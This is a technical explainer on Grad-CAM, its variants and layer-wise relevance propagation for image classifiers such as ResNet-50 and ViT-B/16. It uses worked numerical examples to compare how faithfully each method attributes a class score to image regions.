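# Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation: explanation maps from the layers of convolutional networks and transformers

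## What an explanation map is, and what each layer of a network holds

An explanation map is an array of numbers, each measuring how much one place in an image matters to a chosen output of a neural network. Researchers usually display the array as a heatmap over the image. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe the common colouring, in which red marks places that raise the output and blue marks places that lower it.

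The networks discussed here are image classifiers, which take the pixels of a picture and return one number for each class. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. A classifier can reach high accuracy without anyone knowing which parts of the pictures it relies on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier, in which the body of the car is a reliable cue, while a highway in the background merely tends to appear in the same photographs. If a network relies on the highway, a correct explanation map marks the highway, even though a person would point to the car.

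Two families of methods build explanation maps from a network's internal layers. Grad-CAM weights a layer's activations by their gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output backward, layer by layer. What either method can show depends on the information in those layers.

### The class score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called the class score or logit and written y. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "car" become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

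Most map methods explain the score y rather than the probability, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the quantity to be explained in the same way. The probability of "dog" also depends on the evidence for every other class. If the cat's score falls from 3 to 1 while the dog's stays at 5, the probability of "dog" rises to 96.5%, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. But y alone does not determine which class wins, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A map for the "dog" score may therefore mark places that raise "dog" and "cat" equally.

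### From pixels to a grid of 7 by 7

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter produces a new grid of these sums, called a feature map or channel. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a kernel that detects circles anywhere in an image. A simple non-linear function usually follows, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations.

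From here on, the example of a convolutional network is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer moves its filters two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), which halves the grid to 112 by 112, and a pooling step halves it again. Four stages of convolutions follow, and each stage after the first starts by halving the grid again.

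| Stage | Grid | Channels | Pixels per cell | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 × 4 | 35 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 × 8 | 99 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 × 16 | 291 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 × 32 | 483 |

The grids and channels come from He and colleagues. The last two columns follow from the filter sizes and strides, assuming each halving happens in the first 1 by 1 filter of its stage. From the first stage to the last, the number of places falls by a factor of 64, so position becomes coarser, while the number of channels describing each place grows by a factor of 8.

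A map made from the last stage has only 49 independent values. Software enlarges it to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which produces the smooth blobs seen in such maps. A dog's eye 12 pixels across doesn't get its own value, because it shares a cell with everything else in the same 32 by 32 pixels.

The receptive field is the area of the image whose pixels can affect a given activation. In the last stage it is wider than the image, and each of the 49 cells depends at least slightly on every pixel. Anyone who draws a cell's value over its own 32 by 32 square assumes that the activation comes mainly from the pixels underneath. This is plausible because pixels near the centre of a receptive field reach the cell by many more paths through the filters than pixels at its edge, but the network's design does not guarantee it.

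After the last stage, ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 feature maps over the 49 cells, which discards the positions of the activations. A final layer then computes the 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of those averages.

### What "level of abstraction" means

Kaiming He and colleagues describe deep networks as combining low-, mid- and high-level features, with stacked layers adding more levels. In the usual account, shallow layers (those near the input) respond to edges and textures, intermediate layers to parts such as an ear or a wheel, and deep layers to whole objects. "Level of abstraction" means a position on that scale.

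This is only a tendency. Receptive fields limit what early layers can respond to. An activation in the first stage of ResNet-50 depends on a square at most 35 pixels wide, which is too small to hold a dog that fills the picture. Nothing similar restricts late layers to whole objects, so a channel in the last stage may respond to grass or a colour if that helps to tell the classes apart.

The design of ResNet-50 makes the scale even less clear. Its layers are grouped into blocks, and each block computes F(x) + x, where x is the block's input and F is a sequence of three convolutions. A residual connection carries the added x around the convolutions. Where a stage changes the size of the grid, this shortcut includes a small convolution to make the sizes match. He and colleagues found that the responses of the learned functions F were generally small, so a block tends to adjust its input more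 than replace it. Features from one block can therefore persist into later ones, and a deep layer may carry shallow features along with its own. In any case, a label such as "wheel channel" is a person's interpretation of the images that activate the channel most.

### Vision transformers keep their grid

A vision transformer (ViT) keeps the same grid of patches through all its blocks. ViT-B/16, the base-size model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, divides a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch contains 768 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colours. A linear layer turns these into a vector of 768 features, called a token, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. An extra token, called CLS, starts from the same learned values for every image. All 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks, and a final layer computes the class scores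 from the CLS token alone.

Tokens exchange information through attention. Each block has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel. In one head the computation runs as follows:

1. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers.
2. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of every token (a dot product) and divides each result by 8, the square root of 64.
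3. A softmax turns the 197 results into weights that add up to 1.
4. The head's output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

With only three tokens and scaled products of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each head has its own 197 by 197 matrix of weights, with one row for each token it updates. For each token, the block joins the outputs of the 12 heads into a vector of 768 numbers, mixes them with a linear layer and adds the result to the token through a residual connection. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately, and a second residual connection adds the output to that token.

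A LayerNorm comes before each of these two steps. It subtracts the mean of a token's features from each feature, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each feature by learned constants. Features of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so they become −1, −1, 1 and 1 before the learned constants apply. Features of 2, 2, 10 and 10 give the same result, because LayerNorm discards the overall size of a token's features and keeps their pattern.

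The grid of patches in ViT-B/16 stays 14 by 14 through all 12 blocks. This matches the grid in the third stage of ResNet-50 and has four times as many cells as the grid in its last stage, so a map from a deep layer of ViT-B/16 can be finer than a map from the end of ResNet-50. However, a token's position is a less reliable guide to which part of the image its information came from. Attention can link any two patches from the first block onward, whereas a convolutional network widens its receptive fields step by step. After a few blocks, the token at the dog's ear may hold information from the sky. The residual connections carry the patch's original content forward, which partly ties the token to its place, but no part of the architecture enforces that tie.

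### Sensitivity and contribution

After choosing a layer, we must decide what the numbers in the map should measure. One option is sensitivity, which is how much the class score y would change if a pixel or activation changed slightly, as measured by the gradient. If the gradient of y with respect to a pixel is 0.5, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises y by about 0.005. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all pixels and intermediate activations. A map of the gradients' absolute values is called a saliency map. Because it omits the gradients' signs, it doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

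The other candidate is contribution, meaning how much of the network's actual score is due to a given place. An attribution measures this by dividing the score among the inputs. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital in the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper prints 1,000 here, which does not match its own total). The first investment therefore contributed far more to this outcome, although someone who wants to change the outcome would still use the gradients.

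The contributions in this example are each input multiplied by its gradient. That is the definition of gradient times input, which assigns to input xᵢ the amount

xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model it does exactly what one would want. Neural networks are not linear, and it can fail when a neuron is saturated, meaning that its output has stopped rising with its input. Suppose a neuron outputs its input x, up to a maximum of 1, and the class score is 6 times that output.

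| Input x | Score y | Gradient | Gradient times input | Fall in y if x becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At x = 3 a small change in either direction leaves the score at 6, so the gradient is zero. That is correct as a measure of sensitivity but badly wrong as a measure of contribution, because the whole score depends on x being there. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, since the product is still zero. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formalized this point as an axiom called Sensitivity, which says that if an input differs from a reference in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. They argued that most attribution methods of the time broke either this axiom or a second one, Implementation Invariance, which requires equal attributions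 for any two networks that compute the same function.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from a reference input, or baseline, to the actual input. Suppose the baseline is x = 0, the actual input is x = 3, and the gradient is 6 up to x = 1 and 0 after that. The average gradient is 2, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 3, gives the full score of 6.

The products of gradient and input add up to the class score in a linear model, and results of Ancona and colleagues imply that they also do in a ReLU network without additive constants (biases). Sarpong and Commey's statement that this holds only for linear models is therefore too strict. For example, y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives a score of 4 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The gradients are 2 and −2, so the products are 6 and −2, which sum to 4. Adding a bias of −1 inside the ReLU lowers the score to 2 but leaves the products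 unchanged. Trained networks such as ResNet-50 contain additive constants, so their products generally don't sum to the score.

Multiplying by the input also tends to make an image's map look sharper, and Ancona and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. A pixel with value zero gets no attribution, however high its gradient. If zero encodes black, the method cannot credit black pixels for the score of a black cat. Kaiming He and colleagues subtract each pixel's average value before the image enters the network, so zero stands for an average colour, and pixels of that colour get no attribution instead.

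More than one method depends on a reference in this way. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients gives different results for two baselines, each correct for its own baseline. It credits each input with one half when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input, since only that input has changed.

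The same function shows why one number per input cannot give a complete explanation. Removing either input lowers the score from 1 to 0, which suggests an attribution of 1 for each, but removing both also lowers it by only 1. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for five methods, including gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Unless the model behaves linearly, the attributions from these methods cannot add up to the effect of removing the inputs for every possible group. An explanation map of a real classifier is therefore always incomplete, and different methods get different parts right.

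As with pixels, one can multiply any activation in any layer by its gradient to estimate how much it contributed to the score. In the last stage of ResNet-50, this gives 2,048 products for each of the 49 cells, one per channel, so a method that produces a single number per cell needs a rule for combining the channels.

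## Grad-CAM: weighting feature maps by their gradients

One way to combine the channels is a weighted sum, which multiplies each channel's feature map by a single weight for the chosen class and adds the results. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) proposed this as class activation mapping, or CAM. Grad-CAM and most of its descendants keep the weighted sum and change only how the weights are obtained.

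### CAM and the networks it fits

CAM needs a network that ends the way ResNet-50 does: global average pooling of the last feature maps, then a linear layer that computes the class score y. If wₖ is the weight from channel k to the class, and Aₖ(i, j) is the channel's activation in row i and column j, the CAM map is

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j).

The network averages each channel over the cells and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. Both steps are linear, so reversing their order gives the same score. Taking the weighted sum within each cell first produces the CAM map, whose mean equals y, apart from the constant that the linear layer adds. Zhou and colleagues set that constant to zero because it had almost no effect on accuracy.

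Suppose a 2 by 2 grid has two channels. Channel 1 has an activation of 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and channel 2 has 2 in the top right and bottom left cells and 0 elsewhere. Both channels have a mean of 1, so weights of 3 and 1 give a score of 4. The CAM map is 12 in the top left, 2 in the top right and bottom left, and 0 in the bottom right, and its mean is also 4.

CAM requires each channel to have a single weight that applies in every cell. VGG-16, an older network, sends its feature maps through three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so no single number links a channel to a class. To use CAM on such networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced their final layers with a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear layer, then retrained them on ImageNet. The share of images with a wrong top prediction rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for a VGG network and from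 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, although adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. The resulting maps also explain the rebuilt network rather than the original.

### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild anything. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, estimates each channel's weight from gradients, which are available in any convolutional network. It works as follows:

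1. Run the image through the network and choose a class score y.
2. Run a backward pass from y to the chosen convolutional layer, which gives the gradient of y with respect to every activation in that layer.
3. Average each channel's gradients over the Z cells of the grid to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j)).
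5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Occlusion, in which researchers cover one patch of the image at a time and record how the score changes, needs a forward pass for every patch.

The weight αₖ measures how sensitive the score is to channel k as a whole, wherever in the image the channel's feature appears. If every activation in the channel rose by the same small amount d, the score would change by about Z · αₖ · d.

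On a network where CAM can be used, Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor. Each activation is multiplied by 1/Z in its channel's mean, so the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell. The average of those gradients is also wₖ/Z, which makes the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU equal to the CAM map divided by Z. In the example above, the gradients are 0.75 and 0.25, and the map is 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, a quarter of the CAM values. The factor disappears when software rescales the map for display.

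That rescaling also hides how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so slightly that a person would not notice, yet VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, and the localization is impressive, but it also means that a map can be bright and well placed even when the network gives the class almost no probability.

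The ReLU in step 4 removes negative values, so the map keeps only places that count in favor of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues expected negative values to belong mostly to other objects in the picture. They tested the ReLU and other design choices on ImageNet by drawing a box around the largest bright region of each map and counting an error if the predicted class or the box was wrong.

| Version of Grad-CAM | Localisation error |
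|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65% |
| Without the ReLU | 74.98% |
| Largest gradient per channel in place of the average | 59.96% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |

The ReLU clearly matters for drawing boxes. The evidence for averaging is much weaker, since taking the largest gradient was only 0.3 points worse. Discarding the signs of the gradients (last row) lowered the error, which is surprising at first because it mixes evidence for the class with evidence against it. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so a map can do well in this test without telling classes apart.

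Reversing the sign of every gradient before averaging shows the evidence that the ReLU discards. The resulting map marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

Grad-CAM maps can help find bias in training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and the maps showed it relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers retrained the model on the same number of pictures, but with more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps had suggested that the model was using gender as a cue, and the improvement supported this, though the maps alone could not prove it.

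### The choice of layer, and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last. Deeper layers hold features closer to whole objects, but fully connected layers discard the spatial layout, so the last convolutional layer should offer the best compromise between object-level features and spatial detail. In their tests on AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps located the object less well the closer the chosen layer was to the input.

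A second reason is that a gradient gives a linear approximation of the rest of the network, which is better when fewer nonlinear layers remain between the activations and the score. None remain after the last stage of ResNet-50, so the approximation is exact there.

Grad-CAM's map is coarse because it has the resolution of the last convolutional layer, which is only 14 by 14 even in VGG-16. The map can show that the cat matters for "tiger cat", but not whether the network relied on the stripes or the ears.

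Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, a variant of the saliency map, to recover fine detail. In guided backpropagation, a gradient passes back through a ReLU only if both the gradient and the activation are positive. The resulting map has one value per pixel and shows crisp edges, but it looks nearly the same for every class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, which restricts the detail to the region for the chosen class. For "tiger cat", the product shows the stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog.

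Selvaraju and colleagues showed such maps to 43 online workers, using photographs with two kinds of object, and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers answered correctly in 61.2% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation alone. However, the maps' crispness is a poor reason to trust them, because Guided Grad-CAM also produces convincing maps from networks with randomised weights, as Draelos and Carin (2020) note in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

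### When averaging reverses the evidence

Averaging the gradients loses nothing if they are the same in every cell, as in a network with global average pooling. In other networks, a feature may raise the class score in one place and lower it in another. The next example uses the same activations as before but different gradients.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
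| Channel 1, activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradient | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 2, activation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel 2, gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Place-by-place product | −4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The gradients of channel 1 average to (−1 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, and those of channel 2 also average to 1. Grad-CAM therefore adds the two feature maps, and the top left cell comes out brightest, which marks it as the strongest evidence for the class. But channel 1's gradient in that cell is −1, so the activation of 4 there lowers the class score and is actually the strongest evidence against the class. The average is positive only because of the three cells where channel 1 is inactive.

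The bottom row of the table multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels. Draelos and Carin call this HiResCAM:

H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

It is gradient times input, applied to the activations of a layer. After the ReLU, the top left cell is blank.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact when the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the map comes from the last convolutional layer. In that case y is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, the gradients are the weights, and the values of H add up to y minus the constant. If the example above comes from such a network with a constant of zero, y is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0. Setting the top left activation to zero raises y to 4, as the HiResCAM value predicts and the Grad-CAM value does not.

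The conditions leave out many commonly used networks. Where global average pooling comes before the linear layer, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM all give the same map, so the choice between them makes no difference for the last stage of ResNet-50. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. They acknowledge that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. For example, saturation after the chosen layer can still hide an activation that the score depends on.

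Even where the proof holds, Draelos and Carin's "locations" are cells in the grid of the final feature maps, not pixels. A cell's receptive field can extend far beyond its own square of the image.

Draelos and Carin ran experiments on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn outlines for 20 classes of object. In one, they measured the distance between each map and the locations the model used. HiResCAM necessarily scored zero for every class, because in these networks its map is the standard of comparison. Grad-CAM deviated in all 20 classes, with the largest deviation for airplanes. The researchers also show chest scans in which HiResCAM places the evidence for lung abnormalities inside the lungs, while Grad-CAM places it on the heart and the body wall. These selected examples provide little evidence of how often this happens, but a doctor misled by such a Grad-CAM map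 would wrongly conclude that the model had used the wrong organ.

### What can be said for averaging

In the same study, Grad-CAM was slightly better than HiResCAM at outlining objects. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the hand-drawn outline divided by the total area they cover together. Grad-CAM scored 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet-34 version, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet-121 version. Draelos and Carin also asked online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps, with five workers to a pair. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 53% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%, but for buses they chose HiResCAM more often, by 47% to 38%.

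Draelos and Carin do not accept any of this as evidence that Grad-CAM explains the model better. They are right, because if a car classifier relies on the highway, the correct map would overlap badly with the car. Still, someone who wants rough outlines of objects from a classifier trained only on class labels has a reason to prefer Grad-CAM.

There is a better argument for averaging when nonlinear layers follow the chosen one. The gradient in a single cell can then change sharply with small changes in the image, and an average over 49 or 196 cells is steadier. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly prefer the average to the maximum because they expect noise to disturb the maximum more easily. Averaging also makes the map show where the image contains features that generally raise the class score, which is somewhat different from showing what contributed to it. The two are close for a feature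 that counts the same way everywhere, but not for channel 1 above, and a finished Grad-CAM map does not show which case applies. If the goal is to explain the score of a network that ends in one fully connected layer without pooling, there seems to be little reason to average.

### Other ways to choose the weights

Other researchers kept one weight per channel and looked for better ways to choose it. In the table, g is the gradient in a cell, A is the activation, and S is the sum of the channel's activations over all cells. The last column gives the computation needed for one map from the last stage of ResNet-50.

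| Method | Weight of a channel | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean of g | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM++ | Sum of g / (2 + S·g) over the cells where g is positive | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| XGrad-CAM | Sum of A·g, divided by S | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Score-CAM | Rise in the class score when the network sees only what the channel marks | More than 2,048 forward |

Grad-CAM++ is designed for images with several objects of the same class. Suppose a large dog activates one channel in 8 of 16 cells and a small dog activates another channel in 2 of them. The activations and gradients are 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM weights the channels by 8/16 = 0.5 and 2/16 = 0.125, so the small dog appears a quarter as bright as the large one because it covers fewer cells. Grad-CAM++ weights them by 8/10 = 0.8 and 2/4 = 0.5, so the small dog appears five-eighths as bright.

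The general formula for Grad-CAM++ uses second and third derivatives of the exponential of the score. *FD-CAM* (2022), which introduced a related method, reports that Grad-CAM++ produces more faithful maps for images with several objects, but cautions that these derivatives may be unstable to compute. This is less of a concern in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, because the derivatives reduce to powers of the ordinary gradient and the formula simplifies to the one in the table (up to a factor shared by all channels).

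Grad-CAM++'s treatment of evidence against the class is harder to defend, because it ignores negative gradients. In the two-channel example, this drops the −1 and gives channel 1 a weight of 0.55 and channel 2 a weight of 0.67, so the top left cell is again the brightest, at 2.2 against 1.3. Grad-CAM++ also departs from CAM in networks with global average pooling, such as ResNet-50, where CAM's weights reproduce the score exactly and its own do not. For a channel with CAM weight w and mean activation m, Grad-CAM++ uses a weight of w/(2 + w·m) when w is positive and zero when w is negative.

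Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, object that nobody had explained why the average gradient should be the weight. They derive the weight used in XGrad-CAM from two requirements, sensitivity and conservation. Sensitivity requires the total that a channel adds to the map to equal the fall in the class score when that channel is set to zero. This is stricter than Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of the same name, which only rules out an attribution of zero. Conservation requires the whole map to add up to the class score.

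No choice of weights meets both requirements exactly in every network, so Fu and colleagues minimise the total violation. In a ReLU network, the score equals the sum of all products A·g plus a term from the additive constants in later layers. They ignore this term and a second one, which captures how removing one channel changes the contributions of the others. This gives the weight in the table, an average of the gradients with each cell weighted by its activation. On 1,000 images and five networks, both terms were small on average in the last layer with a spatial grid but large in shallow layers, so the derivation supports XGrad-CAM only near the end of a network.

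In the two-channel example, only the top left cell of channel 1 is active, so XGrad-CAM gives the channel a weight of 4 · (−1)/4 = −1, and its map matches HiResCAM's. Each channel's total over the map is always the same in both methods, but XGrad-CAM applies one weight to all of a channel's cells. If a channel has activations of 2 in two cells, with gradients of 1 and −1, its weight is zero and both cells get zero, whereas HiResCAM gives them 2 and −2.

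The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) incorrectly lists implementation invariance among the axioms behind XGrad-CAM. Fu and colleagues say that gradient-based CAM methods violate it, because the map depends on the chosen layer, and two networks that compute the same function can have different layers.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes each channel's weight from a forward pass instead of gradients. The method enlarges the channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where the channel is active stay visible. The network then processes this masked image, and the weight depends on how far the class score rises above the score for a baseline, such as a black image. Saturation distorts the weights less because the method directly measures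 the effect of a large change in the input rather than extrapolating from a tiny one.

Score-CAM may credit a channel for features that other channels detect, because a masked image contains everything under the mask. A channel that responds to collars, for example, may get a high weight for "dog" because its mask also reveals the dog's neck. Masked images also look unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Score-CAM needs one forward pass per channel, so on ResNet-50 it takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM avoids masks by setting one channel at a time to zero and recording the fall in the score, but Fu and colleagues call it time-consuming because it needs hundreds of forward passes per image.

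*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021), like Score-CAM, addresses the concern that gradients can understate how much the score depends on a feature. It replaces them with terms based on Integrated Gradients, which requires a forward and a backward pass for each step between the baseline and the image. Relevance-CAM instead takes its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation, and LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight. Both were designed to produce usable maps from shallower layers, where a single average gradient per channel works worst.

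## Layer-wise relevance propagation: sharing out the score backward

A Grad-CAM map describes one layer, and interpolation stretches it over the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead carries the class score back to the pixels. It divides the score among the neurons just below the output, divides each neuron's part among that neuron's own inputs, and repeats this until every pixel has a part. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) and called these parts relevance, written R.

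After a normal forward pass, the output neuron of the chosen class gets relevance y and all other output neurons get zero. In each backward step, every neuron sends messages to its inputs, each carrying some of its relevance. Two conditions apply:

1. The messages that a neuron sends add up to its own relevance.
2. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives.

Together they keep the total relevance the same in every layer, so the relevance of the pixels adds up to y. This property is called conservation. The same scheme works for a convolutional layer, because each activation in a feature map is a neuron whose inputs are the activations under the filter. Like computing a gradient, LRP takes one forward and one backward pass.

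The two conditions leave open how large each message should be. A propagation rule settles that, and researchers have proposed several.

### Five rules and one neuron

Let aᵢ be the activation of input i and wᵢⱼ the weight from input i to neuron j. The input's contribution to the neuron is zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ, and the neuron's total zⱼ is the sum of the contributions from all its inputs, plus a bias if it has one. A raised plus or minus keeps only the positive or negative part of a number, so 3⁺ = 3 and (−1)⁺ = 0.

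A neuron with three inputs of 1, weights of 3, 1 and −1, and no bias has an output of 3. Suppose its relevance is also 3.

| Rule | Fraction of Rⱼ sent to input i | Relevance of the inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 3, 1, −1 | 3 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) | 2.25, 0.75, −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₕ aₕ(wₕⱼ + γwₕⱼ⁺) | 2.57, 0.86, −0.43 | 3 |
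| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁻ | 4.5, 1.5, −3 | 3 |
| Z-plus | zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺ | 2.25, 0.75, 0 | 3 |

When an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from each. The rules differ mainly in how they treat negative evidence, which in this example comes from the third input.

The basic rule lets negative evidence cancel positive evidence one for one, so it becomes unstable when the two nearly balance. If the third weight were −3.9, the neuron's output would be only 0.1. If the neuron still received a relevance of 3 from the layer above, its inputs would get 90, 30 and −117, which add up to 3 but are individually far too large.

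The epsilon rule limits this by enlarging the denominator. With ε = 1, the same inputs get 8.2, 2.7 and −10.6, and the rule absorbs about nine-tenths of the neuron's relevance, compared with a quarter (0.75 of 3) in the table. The rule shrinks all of a neuron's messages by the same factor, so positive and negative evidence keep their proportions within each neuron, but neurons with weak or conflicting inputs pass on less relevance.

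The gamma rule strengthens positive weights before sharing out the score, on the assumption that negative evidence is real but should count for less. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches z-plus. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger γ, especially in lower layers, makes maps more robust and brings them closer to the Shapley value. The Shapley value is an input's average effect over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

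The alpha-beta rule shares out positive and negative evidence separately, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. (Bach and colleagues add the two terms and require α + β = 1, so β = 1 here is β = −1 in their formula.) The inputs that contribute negatively receive a combined −β times the output, however small their contributions. If the third weight were −0.01, the output would be 3.99, and with α = 2 and β = 1 the third input would get −3.99 for a contribution of −0.01, which is hard to defend as a division of the score.

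Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, point out a further problem. A strongly active neuron gets most of the positive relevance from the neurons it excites and most of the negative relevance from those it inhibits. The two can cancel, leaving an influential neuron with almost no relevance. On a photograph of a dog, high positive and high negative relevance appeared in the same places, and adding them left small red and blue spots side by side. Their method ranks neurons by the size of their influence, whatever its sign, and gives negative values to the least influential. The resulting maps separate object from background more clearly, but a negative value no longer means evidence against the class.

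Z-plus is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. It ignores negative evidence, so the third input appears irrelevant even though it lowered the output by 1. In tests by Ancona and colleagues, negative evidence did matter, because removing pixels with negative attributions raised the class score. However, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that while α = 2 with β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, z-plus was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

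### How much conservation settles

All the rules in the table except epsilon conserve relevance, yet they give the third input anything from −3 to 0. Conservation is therefore not enough to determine which map is right. Bach and colleagues accept this, defining LRP as a set of constraints that many solutions satisfy. Their counterexample shares the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, which would give 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6 in the example above. These values have the correct sum, but they count evidence against the output as evidence for it.

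*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two cases that are even less informative. One map spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. Both conserve the score and contain no negative values when the score is positive, but neither depends on which pixels the network used.

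Further constraints help only a little. Bach and colleagues suggest that a larger positive contribution should never receive less relevance than a smaller one if the neuron's total and its relevance are both positive. For our neuron, this rules out 0, 3, 0 but still allows 1, 1, 1 and 3, 0, 0. The objection is therefore correct, and justifying any LRP map requires justifying the rule that produced it.

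Conservation is still useful because it gives the map a scale. If "tiger cat" has a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 20, their LRP maps add up to 2 and 20, whereas Grad-CAM maps rescaled for display can look equally bright. LRP maps lose this advantage if software rescales them too.

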